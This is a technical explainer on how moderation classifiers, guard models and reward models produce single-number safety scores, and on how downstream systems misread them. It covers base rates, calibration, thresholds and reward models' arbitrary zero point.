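# How downstream systems use and misuse single-number safety scores

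## What a safety score is and how it reaches other systems

A safety score is a single number that a model outputs for how harmful, risky or acceptable an input, an output or an action is. Online platforms use these scores to find abusive comments, chatbot companies use them to block dangerous requests, and AI developers use them to train new models. The model that produces the score is the upstream model, and any program, team or institution that acts on the score is a downstream system. The people who build a downstream system often had no part in building the upstream model and have never seen its training data. They receive a number, usually between 0 and 1, and have to decide what to do with it.

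### How models produce the number

Three kinds of model produce most of these scores. Toxicity and moderation classifiers are trained on texts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. They convert their raw output z into a score with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) describes an open-source classifier, Detoxify, that works this way. Its original version was trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages.

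A guard model is a language model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained one at Meta to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", and they took the score from the probability of that first word. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives the formula for the score as e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe)), where z is the raw value the model assigns to each word. Some newer guards return scores without generating text. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) released one that returns 14 scores at once, one for each category of harm.

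Reward models score responses to a prompt. Developers train them on pairs of responses where a person or another AI preferred one. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, the network ends in a linear layer that outputs one number r for each response, with no upper or lower limit, and training pushes e^r(preferred) / (e^r(preferred) + e^r(rejected)) towards 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, but developers then use the trained model to score single responses, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) points out.

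### One moderation response and where it can go

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's free moderation service, includes a full response for one image, a frame from a war film. The response has a typical layout. It gives the model's name, "omni-moderation-latest", and an overall "flagged" value, which is true here. For each of 13 categories of harm, it then gives a true or false value, a score, and a list of whether text or image contributed. Violence is marked true with a score of 0.86, graphic violence is marked false with 0.38, and every other score is below 0.003. OpenAI describes each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content of that category. The response does not include the threshold at which a category is marked true.

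A video platform that receives this response could use the score as a filter, hiding the frame if 0.86 is above the platform's own limit. It could also use the score as a router, letting low-scoring frames through and sending the others to a slower check that uses more resources. *PGuard* (2026) describes such a cascade, in which a fast guard scores all traffic and only flagged content goes on to a separate guard that reasons about it. In *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), the system refuses prompts with an unsafe score of at least 0.43, sends prompts to review if the classifier's uncertainty is too high, and allows the rest.

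The platform will probably also log the 0.86. If the uploader complains a year later, the log entry becomes part of an audit trail, and someone who has never heard of the moderation service may have to explain it. Human moderators may also be working through a review queue that lists the highest scores first.

These uses are legitimate. OpenAI itself proposes filtering and routing, and advises developers to check the flag first and then inspect the categories and scores "for logging, routing, audit trails, or human-review queues". It also warns them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision", because a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag by discussing the harmful thing it refuses to help with. A system that blocks on the flag would then delete the answer the developer wanted.

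The scores have also become easier to obtain. OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026) record that since June 2026 a developer can add one field to a text-generation request and receive moderation scores for both the prompt and the answer in the same reply. Even a program that never needed a moderation step can now easily collect them.

Safety scores also have uses that the guide doesn't list. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, wanted to train a guard model for Taiwan and had about 76,000 forum posts, too many for people to label. They ran OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, over the posts and used the scores to pick 2,009 for human annotators. The harmless examples in the final training data came from texts with low scores. Two general-purpose scores therefore helped determine what the new model learned from, even though the researchers were building it because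 general-purpose guards misjudge Taiwanese text.

### Thresholds, rates and a worked example

A downstream system acts when a score is above (or below) a set value, called a threshold. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard that scores a chatbot's answer token by token as it appears (a token is a word or a piece of one), but notes that "a probability per token is not yet a decision". Its rule calls an answer unsafe when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The guard only provides this signal, and the application decides whether to cut the answer off, replace the rest or send it to review.

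How good a threshold is depends on four quantities. For example, a chatbot might receive 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful. A detector flags 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all items that are harmful, here 2%. The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 180 out of 670, or 27%. Even with this high detection rate and low false-alarm rate, a moderator who opens the flagged items will find almost three harmless ones for every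 harmful one.

If anything, the example slightly overstates how well current guards perform. Ovalle and colleagues set the threshold of each guard they tested so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items on their benchmark. At that setting, their own guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses, and the next best open models caught about 66% of each.

Precision follows from the other three quantities:

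precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

Precision depends on how much of the traffic is harmful, even when the detector and threshold stay the same. If half of the requests are harmful, precision is 95%. At a prevalence of 10% it is 67%, at 2% it is 27%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%. When harmful requests are rare, the 5% of harmless requests that are wrongly flagged outnumber them. At a prevalence as low as 0.1%, a lower false-alarm rate raises precision far more than a higher detection rate can. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that, with the same 90% detection rate and a prevalence of 0.1%, a defence that wrongly stops only 0.1% of harmless interactions reaches a precision of 47.4%.

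This matters because test sets usually contain much more harm than real traffic does. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text-safety service on synthetic messages, about half of them harmful, and measured a precision of 96% to 100% on the English ones, depending on the category. From the same results, Tuzhykov calculated lower bounds on precision of 8% to 20% for traffic in which 1% of messages are harmful, using the pessimistic end of the statistical uncertainty. The true precision may well be higher, since the service flagged no harmless English messages in three of the six categories, but about 120 harmless messages per category are too few to establish that.

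*Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that the Polish guard model of that name had a precision of 77.65% on real user prompts, against 31.55%, 13.62% and 11.36% for three other guards. *Baszta* (2026) adds that only a few per cent of those prompts were harmful, compared with 43.7% of one common Polish test set, and that a guard that flags prompts readily can do well on such a set but have very low precision on live traffic. All the guards saw the same prompts, so prevalence alone cannot explain the gap between them. Low prevalence magnifies the effect on precision of differences in their false-alarm rates, which a test set with more harmful prompts would have hidden. The ranking of guards on one kind of data is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on the other.

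### Ranking and calibration

A score can be useful for ranking items or for estimating how likely they are to have a property, and people often mistake evidence of one use for evidence of the other. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score is calibrated for a stated population if, among the items scored p, a share p have the property. If the war film's score of 0.86 were calibrated on a platform's images, 86% of the images with that score would show violence.

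A score can easily rank items well without being calibrated. For example, squaring every score changes 0.86 to 0.74 but keeps the items in the same order. The AUROC therefore stays the same, even though any calibration is lost.

A good ranking also doesn't guarantee good decisions. On English messages about gambling harm, the risk score in Tuzhykov's test had an AUROC of 1.000, meaning that some threshold would have separated every harmful case from every harmless one. The service's recommended actions still missed 14.4% of the harmful cases.

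The AUROC also does not account for prevalence. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, built detectors that check the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken it over. One of them had an AUROC of 0.879, which most readers would call good. When 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%, because a detector's false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of harmless traffic.

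Calibration is defined for a stated population, so a score calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another. Suppose a score of 0.8 is calibrated on data of which half is harmful. The odds of harm at that score are 4 to 1, and since the odds before seeing the score were even, the score multiplies them by 4. In traffic where only 2% of items are harmful, the odds before seeing the score are 2 to 98. The model still outputs 0.8, but the odds of harm at that score are now 4 × 2/98, or about 0.08, which is a probability of roughly 7.5%. This assumes that harmful items still look like the old harmful items, and harmless ones like the old harmless ones.

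### Why the number travels and its context does not

A number between 0 and 1 fits in any database column, and any program can sort, average or compare such numbers without a record of where they came from. Some context is lost each time a score is passed on, often for sensible reasons. A developer who wants one figure per item may take the highest category score, as Inan and colleagues did to compare moderation services in 2023 and as Ovalle and colleagues do with their 14 outputs. For the war film, that leaves 0.86, without the category or the fact that the score came from an image. A wrapper, which is software that calls an upstream model and passes on its score in its own format, might then store the figure in a column called "risk", where nobody can tell whether it refers to a battle scene or a threat. Storing the model's name as well would only partly help, because "latest" refers to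 whatever version OpenAI is running, and OpenAI warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

Engineers at Google described the general problem before guard models existed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) lists the "plain-old-data type smell" among the warning signs of a badly built system, meaning that machine-learning systems pass rich information around as raw decimals and integers. They argue that in a robust system, a parameter would indicate whether it is a decision threshold or something else, and a prediction would include information about the model that made it and how to use it, both of which are missing from a bare score such as 0.86.

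The same paper calls a downstream system an undeclared consumer if it uses a model's output without the model's owner knowing. This happens without any bad intent when one team makes its model's predictions widely available, or writes them to files or logs, without restricting access. Another team needs a similar signal and has a deadline, and Sculley and colleagues observe that engineers under pressure use whatever is most convenient. The two systems then depend on each other, but only the second team knows. If the owner improves the model, the other system may get worse, and its operators won't know why. That system's actions may also affect the data the model receives next.

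It is hard to establish how often this happens. Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and offered no counts. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies and found undeclared consumers in six, including the Google paper, and problems with unstable data in 27. In their example, which is plausible but not a documented incident, a marketing team quietly reuses a model that sorts customer-support messages by sentiment, and an update to the model then corrupts the team's reports. Six mentions in 60 studies may mean that the problem is uncommon, but researchers will rarely find a dependency by asking an owner who does not know about it.

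Off-label use means using a score for a decision it was not built or validated for. It was an obvious first step when companies began to put safeguards around chatbots. Inan and colleagues called reusing tools made for moderating online posts "a reasonable starting point", but objected that none of those tools distinguished a user who asks for something dangerous from an assistant that provides it. People also reuse thresholds. *"You" Is Not Toxic* applies a cut-off of 0.6 to Detoxify, taken from an earlier study of online conversations that had used it for Perspective, a different model with its own scale. The paper explains where the cut-off came from and repeats the analysis with cut-offs that make each classifier flag the same share of comments as the reference labels do. A dashboard that reuses the same 0.6 is unlikely to include either the explanation or the second analysis.

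## What the number means where it is produced

A score of 0.8 can mean at least five things, depending on the model. It may be the probability that the content is harmful, a grade for how serious the harm is, or an estimate of how many readers would object. It may also show only how strongly the model leans towards the label "harmful", or where the item ranks among others. Vendors and researchers use all five readings, sometimes for the same service, and a developer who picks the wrong one can make bad decisions even if the model works as intended.

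| Reading | What 0.8 would mean | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 80% of items with this score are harmful | Label a sample of items that score about 0.8 and count |
| Severity | The harm is near the top of a scale of seriousness | Compare the score with human grades of seriousness |
| Share of people | 80% of a stated group would object | Ask many members of that group about the same item |
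| Model confidence | The model strongly favours the label "harmful" | Compare confidence with how often the model is right |
| Rank | The item is a likelier case of harm than one scoring 0.7 | Check how often the order of two items is correct |

Comments with high probability scores are often less severe than comments with low ones. A comment with a mild swear word definitely contains profanity, so a good profanity classifier scores it close to 1. A veiled threat may correctly score only 0.4 on a threat classifier, because it may not be a threat. A moderator who sorts comments by score, thinking it measures severity, reviews the swear word before the possible threat.

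The share of people who find a comment toxic is also a separate quantity. Suppose that share is 60%. An ideal model trained on majority votes scores the comment 1, because the majority label is "toxic", while an ideal model trained to predict the share scores it 0.6.

Confidence is the least informative score for a developer because it describes the model rather than the content. It can be read as a probability of harm only after someone has compared it with correct labels and found that the two match.

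### What the vendors document

Microsoft's content filter grades the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, rating each as safe, low, medium or high, according to the company's *Content filter severity levels*. Microsoft's *Public Preview*, the announcement of its content-safety service, gives the levels as 0, 2, 4 and 6. These numbers are labels for grades, so a 4 doesn't mean that the content is twice as harmful as a 2, or twice as likely to be harmful.

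OpenAI documents its scores as measures of the model's confidence. The 0.86 for the frame from the war film means that the model has fairly high confidence that the frame shows violence. A photograph of a playground scuffle could get the same score if the model had equal confidence that it showed violence.

AssemblyAI, a speech-recognition company, separates probability from severity. Its *How do content moderation severity scores work* describes three scores for each kind of sensitive content detected. There is one score per severity level, and the three always sum to 1. A developer can use them to distinguish content that is certainly of medium severity from content that is equally likely to be mild or severe, whereas a single average would give both the same value.

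Google has described Perspective's scores in several ways. Its launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, said that Perspective scored comments by their similarity to comments that people had called toxic. The service's website, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, says the scores are based on "the perceived impact the text may have in a conversation". In VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, an engineer at Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, calls the scores probabilities and says that a mid-range score indicates low confidence.

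Jigsaw's documentation for developers also described the score as the share of people who would perceive a comment as toxic, and researchers have repeated this interpretation. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), which uses Perspective to measure the toxicity of social media users, explains that a score of 0.7 means 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. This conflicts with the engineer's account, in which a mid-range score means the model has low confidence. If the score is a share of people, 0.5 means that readers are evenly split, and the model may predict that split with high confidence.

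The share of people who call a comment toxic also depends on who is asked. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 participants about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Even people with similar training can differ widely. When Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, gave the same 1,000 tweets to five experienced annotators, one labeled 12 of them toxic and another labeled 103.

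### Perspective's definition and its labels

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Google is closing the service at the end of 2026, but its scores will remain in datasets and published results.

Perspective publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the part about leaving to a meeting at the start of the project between the developers and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted. The meeting convinced the developers that abuse drives people out of conversations, and they set out to detect language that does this.

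The public definition has two conditions, and a comment must meet both. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for annotators let them label a comment toxic if it met either one. An insult between friends who enjoy trading them is rude but drives nobody away. A polite but very graphic description of an operation might drive people away without being rude. Neither fits the public definition, yet an annotator could label both toxic. Perspective was trained on these labels, so a score of 0.9 can be correct by the standard of its training data even when the definition on its website excludes the comment.

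It is also uncertain whether toxic comments make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), in which people spent less time on social media after the researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. The original concern may still hold, because the people who stay longer may not be the people under attack. But the result suggests that the effect depends on the reader, and Perspective scored each piece of text without information about the reader, the speaker, the target or the conversation.

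Hartmann and colleagues report a finding by Talas and Hutchings (2023) that Perspective used only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that Jigsaw's published documentation did not mention. *Polarized Patterns* combined each user's texts before measuring that user's toxicity. If a long combined text was sent to Perspective as a single request, the score would reflect only the first 501 characters.

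### From a half-toxic dataset to real traffic

Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's raw scores before releasing them. According to Jigsaw's technical documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues cite, it normalised the scores on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. Vidgen and colleagues say that Jigsaw used isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from raw scores to the observed share of toxic comments. As they understand it, the main purpose was to keep 0.8 useful as a cut-off for moderators whenever Jigsaw updated the model.

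A score can be calibrated for a dataset in which half the comments are toxic and still be wrong for almost any website, where toxic comments are much rarer. Hartmann and colleagues call the resulting scores uncalibrated because they correspond to no real-world quantity, but that description is less exact.

The odds calculation that turned 0.8 into 7.5% earlier works for any score and any prevalence. If a score s is calibrated where half of the items are toxic, then in traffic with prevalence π:

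probability of toxicity = s × π / (s × π + (1 − s) × (1 − π))

For a score of 0.7 and a prevalence of 2%, this is 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.294), or 4.5%. At a prevalence of 20% it is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 37%.

| Score, calibrated at 50% prevalence | Probability at 20% prevalence | Probability at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 67% |

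At 2% prevalence, a comment needs a score of about 0.991 to have a 70% chance of being toxic. Correcting scores for prevalence never changes the order of the items, so a moderator who works through a sorted queue can ignore the correction, but anyone who reads the score as a probability needs it.

Vidgen and colleagues measured how far raw Perspective scores could be from actual probabilities. They took 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election and drew 50 from each band of scores (0 to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.1 and so on). Five annotators labelled each tweet, and the majority label was used. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2. The scores ranked the tweets well, with an AUROC of 0.899, so the error was mostly in the scale. When the researchers fitted a new scale to 80% of the labels and tested it on the rest, the mean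 squared error fell from 0.25 to 0.06.

Such an error matters most when someone adds scores up. If 50 tweets each have a 0.2 probability of being toxic, about 10 should be toxic. But if each has a raw score of 0.7, adding up the scores gives 35. Vidgen and colleagues warn that this inflates estimates of how much abuse a politician receives. They say such scores are usually ordinal, meaning that a higher score indicates a higher chance of abuse, but a score twice as high does not indicate twice the chance.

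The formula explains only part of their result. It would convert a score of 0.7 to a probability of 0.2 if just under 10% of tweets were toxic, but toxic tweets were probably rarer than that. One candidate, Ivan Lewis, received about 3,700 tweets, of which only ten scored above 0.7. At a lower prevalence the formula predicts a probability below 0.2, so it probably overcorrects here. It assumes that toxic and harmless tweets each get the same spread of scores as the toxic and harmless comments in Jigsaw's dataset. This was unlikely to hold exactly, because tweets to politicians differ from the comments Jigsaw used to normalise the scores. A team that wants probabilities for its own traffic therefore has to label some of it.

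### Where Perspective measured something else

Correcting for prevalence doesn't help if the score measures a different property from the one the user cares about. Perspective was convenient for political scientists who wanted to measure incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared its scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so at a threshold that caught 90% of the uncivil tweets, at most about 20% of the flagged tweets would have been uncivil.

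F1 also falls when the property is rare, which may explain some of this result. But Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*. They tested Perspective on news that people had annotated for civility and judged toxicity models inadequate for the purpose. A model trained on rude online comments is unlikely to detect a politician's contempt when it is expressed in polite words.

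Language is another source of error. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) includes a short sentence that Perspective scored 0.97 with an English obscenity and 0.10 with a Hindi word of the same meaning. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

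Their larger experiment is better evidence. From 73 million tweets in seven countries, they found words that were unusually common in the tweets that Perspective rated as toxic. They put these words into 33 template sentences and recorded how the scores changed. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores, most for sentences that started in the middle of the range. Some local slurs barely changed them. The researchers also asked people in each country to rate how offensive the words were. Indian raters found the group of words that included "muslim" no more offensive than a group that hardly affected the scores. Nigerian raters found the corresponding group somewhat more offensive, so not every such increase was an error by local standards.

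*Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective gave German texts higher toxicity scores than texts in any other language tested, both in Twitter conversations and in summaries of random Wikipedia articles. Encyclopaedia summaries are rarely toxic in any language, so the content can hardly explain the difference. The difference matters even when the score is used only to rank comments. In a multilingual review queue, harmless German comments may come before English ones that are worse.

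Hartmann and colleagues also caution that the long list of criticisms of Perspective does not show that it was worse than its closed competitors. Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and its own tests for bias, which made Perspective's failures unusually easy to find. No comparable evidence exists for the competitors.

### Scores from a guard model's first word

A guard model's score usually comes from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at the start of its answer. The software discards every other token and rescales these two probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives "unsafe" 6%, "safe" 2% and all other tokens together 92%. The score is 0.06 / 0.08, or 0.75, and someone who sees only that score can't tell that the model would probably have started its answer with another token.

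The score measures how likely the model is to output one of two words rather than the other. Training on labelled examples can bring the score closer to the probability of harm, but only for data like those examples, which are often balanced between safe and unsafe. The guard in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. It converts that comparison into a probability by explicitly assuming that the two labels are equally common, so the base-rate correction applies to it just as it does to Perspective.

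The preference between the two words also depends on how the question is asked. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested seven models that accept both images and text. They wrote 15 versions of the prompt that asks whether an input is safe. All versions had the same task, labels and answer position, and differed only in their wording and in what the model could write after its verdict. They scored every input in two public benchmarks, of 2,037 and 4,031 items, with all 15 versions.

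Scores for the same input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. At a standard deviation of 0.2, an image with a mean score of 0.5 would commonly get 0.3 from one wording and 0.7 from another. Paraphrases within the same answer format accounted for 87% of this variation. The models misclassified the inputs with the most variable scores more often.

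The scores were also overconfident. Weng and colleagues defined confidence as the probability a model gave to the label it rated most likely. For each model and benchmark, they examined the prompt that produced probabilities of median quality. With those prompts, average confidence was 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points higher than accuracy. A model that was right 60% of the time would therefore have an average confidence of 77.5% to 93.7%.

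Another test compared the scores with a constant 0.5 for every input, using negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 1% gets a penalty of 4.6, while 0.5 always gets 0.69. For every model on both benchmarks, the median prompt did worse on this measure than the constant 0.5, which carries no information about the input. The models did have useful information, since the average over all 15 prompts had an AUROC of 0.731, and a constant score can't rank anything.

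Labelled data improved the scores, but much of the improvement did not carry over to a second benchmark. The researchers used one benchmark's training data to choose a prompt and fit a correction for each model. The average gap between the score and the observed share of unsafe items was 0.042 on that benchmark's test data and 0.133 on the other benchmark. The share of unsafe items was similar in the two (38% and 43%), so prevalence explains little of the difference. The content also differed, and a base-rate correction can't adjust for that.

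Weng and colleagues tested general-purpose models prompted to act as classifiers. Dedicated guard models usually come with a fixed prompt, so their scores may vary less in practice, but they are still far from perfectly calibrated. Lek and colleagues measured an average calibration gap of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.0875 for their own guard. When they fed a prompt to several conventional guards one piece at a time, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving the phrase could reverse it.

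Wording is also a problem when customers write the safety policy themselves, as many recent guards allow. Weng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hu in which paraphrasing a policy changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points. Two companies that use the same guard with differently worded versions of one policy may therefore get scores that aren't comparable.

### What a calibrated risk could refer to

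Before anyone can calibrate a score, they have to specify the event whose probability it estimates. "This answer is harmful" is a poor choice, because reasonable people disagree about it and no later event settles the question. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an observable event. While a chatbot's answer is still appearing, the guard estimates the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe.

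They obtained the target values by repeated sampling. After the chatbot had written a few tokens, they let it continue 16 times from the same point and had another model, CalibEval, judge each complete answer. If 4 of the 16 were unsafe, the target was 0.25. They then trained the guard to predict this share from the probabilities the chatbot assigned to its first tokens, so that the guard could be used without repeated sampling.

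A score of 0.25 from this guard means that if the chatbot continued many times from this point, CalibEval would judge about a quarter of its answers unsafe. On one dataset with the chatbot Qwen3-8B, the average gap between prediction and target was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the best competing method. The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained to predict this quantity, while most of its competitors were built to classify existing text.

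The definition also shows that even a well-specified risk depends on many conditions. CalibEval's mistakes carry over into the score. The score refers to continuations of at most 512 tokens at one randomness setting, and a different setting could change the share of unsafe answers. Each target is also imprecise because it is based on only 16 samples. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error is 0.125. The score does not measure severity, since an answer with one offensive remark and an answer with working instructions for a weapon each count as one unsafe answer.

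Hartmann and colleagues would prefer that toxicity scores instead reflect how much people agree, so that the score shows when a comment is contested. This again makes the score a share of people, so developers have to say whose opinions count. Both proposals are defensible, and a program that receives 0.25 would have to be written for the one the developers had adopted.

### How the description changes on the way

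A score's meaning can change when someone describes it in new words, even if the number stays the same. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a post on DeepLearning.AI's forum, quotes earlier OpenAI documentation that described the moderation scores as the model's confidence that an input violates OpenAI's policy and warned, "The scores should not be interpreted as probabilities."

Mozilla.ai, an AI company that Mozilla founded, offers a wrapper that lets developers call many guards through one interface. Its page *OpenAI Moderation* describes the classifier's output as "a calibrated per-category probability score". A developer who reads only this page has good reason to treat 0.8 as an 80% chance of a violation.

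There may have been grounds for the wrapper's change. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, says that the newer "omni" models came with a description of the score as a "probability of policy violation", and Mozilla.ai's page links to OpenAI's announcement of those models. OpenAI may have changed its description of the score when it changed the model. But the wrapper's page doesn't name a population for which the scores are calibrated. It refers to a 2023 paper about the original service for the calibration method, although it also says that the current model derives from GPT-4o. Its "Benchmarks" section has no results yet.

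The wrapper also reports the highest of the 13 category scores as a single score, which can understate the probability that an input violates at least one rule even if every category score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an input has a 0.4 probability of being harassment, a 0.4 probability of being a threat of violence and no chance of violating any other rule. The probability that it violates at least one rule is 0.4 if the two always occur together, 0.64 if they are independent and 0.8 if they never coincide. The wrapper reports 0.4 in all three cases. By default, it rejects content if this maximum exceeds 0.5 or if OpenAI has flagged the content, so it would accept this input unless OpenAI flagged it under its own undisclosed threshold.

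The same library has a wrapper for Microsoft's service, but its score has a different meaning. According to *Azure Content Safety*, the score is the maximum or average severity across categories, rescaled from 0 to 1. If the wrapper divides by the top grade of 6, content of medium severity (a 4) gets 0.67. For OpenAI's service, 0.67 in the same field means the model was moderately confident about its strongest category, however mild the content. A developer can switch between the services without changing the rest of the program, which will then keep comparing the new scores with the old ones.

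## Reward-model outputs used as absolute scores

A reward model's score has no natural zero. A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people labelled individually, so its score at least refers to a label, but most reward models learn only from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons show which response someone preferred, but not whether either was good or how they compare with responses to other prompts. Downstream systems still receive one number per response, which is easy to mistake for an absolute measure of quality.

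### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from paired comparisons. It is the source of the training formula with e^r(preferred) and e^r(rejected) given earlier. If r(x,y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rewrites that formula as the probability that someone prefers response y1 to response y2:

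P(y1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)))

The probability the reward model assigns to people choosing one response over another is the sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the response people chose.

Now add a number c(x) to every reward, where c(x) can differ between prompts but is the same for all responses to one prompt. The difference between two rewards becomes:

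(r(x,y1) + c(x)) − (r(x,y2) + c(x)) = r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)

The loss depends on the rewards only through such differences, so no choice of c(x) changes it.

Suppose a reward model gives two responses to a recipe request rewards of 3 and 1, and two responses to a tax question rewards of −1 and −3. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the model predicts that 88% of people would prefer the first response in each pair. A cutoff at 0 accepts both recipes and rejects both tax answers. Subtracting 4 from every recipe reward and adding 4 to every tax reward would not change the training loss, so the comparisons give no reason to choose one set of rewards over the other. With the shifted rewards, however, the same cutoff would reject both recipes and accept both tax answers.

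The same formula causes much less trouble when it ranks chess players or chatbots. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a public ranking of 130 chatbots, each with more than 26,000 comparisons on average. Chains of comparisons link all the chatbots, so the scores are fixed except for a single constant that can be added to all of them. When people compare only responses to the same prompt, no chain links one prompt to another, so a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt.

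Two common adjustments don't solve the problem. Shifting all rewards so that they average 0 over a dataset removes only one constant and leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. Applying the sigmoid to a single reward turns 3 into 0.95 and −1 into 0.27, but 0.95 is the probability that people would prefer the response to a hypothetical response to the same prompt with a reward of 0, not the probability that the response is good. The training data don't determine how good that hypothetical response would be.

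Even careful descriptions can encourage this mistake. Lambert's chapter first describes reward models as outputting "a probability of a certain input being 'of high quality'", and explains in parentheses that this refers to the chosen answer in a pair. Without the parentheses, the sentence would describe a different kind of model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explicitly warns against interpreting the raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects.

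### Which uses survive

Whether a use of rewards is safe from this problem depends on whether c(x) cancels out.

| Use of the rewards | Does c(x) cancel? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of n responses to one prompt | Yes | All n rewards move together |
| Making preferred–rejected pairs to train another model | Yes | Both responses answer the same prompt |
| Comparing two chatbots on the same prompts | Yes | Both averages contain the same constants |
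| Filtering a dataset at a fixed reward | No | All the responses to a prompt can move across the cutoff |
| Blocking outputs with low rewards | No | The cutoff can be lenient on one prompt and strict on another |
| Averaging rewards on a dashboard | Only if the prompts stay the same | A new mix of prompts changes the average |
| Finding the prompts a chatbot handles worst | No | The constants can determine the order |

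In principle, c(x) also does no harm when training a chatbot to earn the highest average reward. It adds the same amount to every answer to a given prompt, so it can't change which answers are best. In practice, large differences between prompts may still make training less stable. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for wanting scores that are comparable across prompts.

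The average reward on a dashboard can fall because the mix of requests changed, even if the chatbot's answers are as good as before. In the example above, the average reward is 2 for recipes and −2 for tax answers. If recipes drop from 80% of requests one week to 20% the next, the overall average falls from 1.2 to −1.2. A team can avoid this by scoring answers to the same set of prompts every week, which keeps the constants the same.

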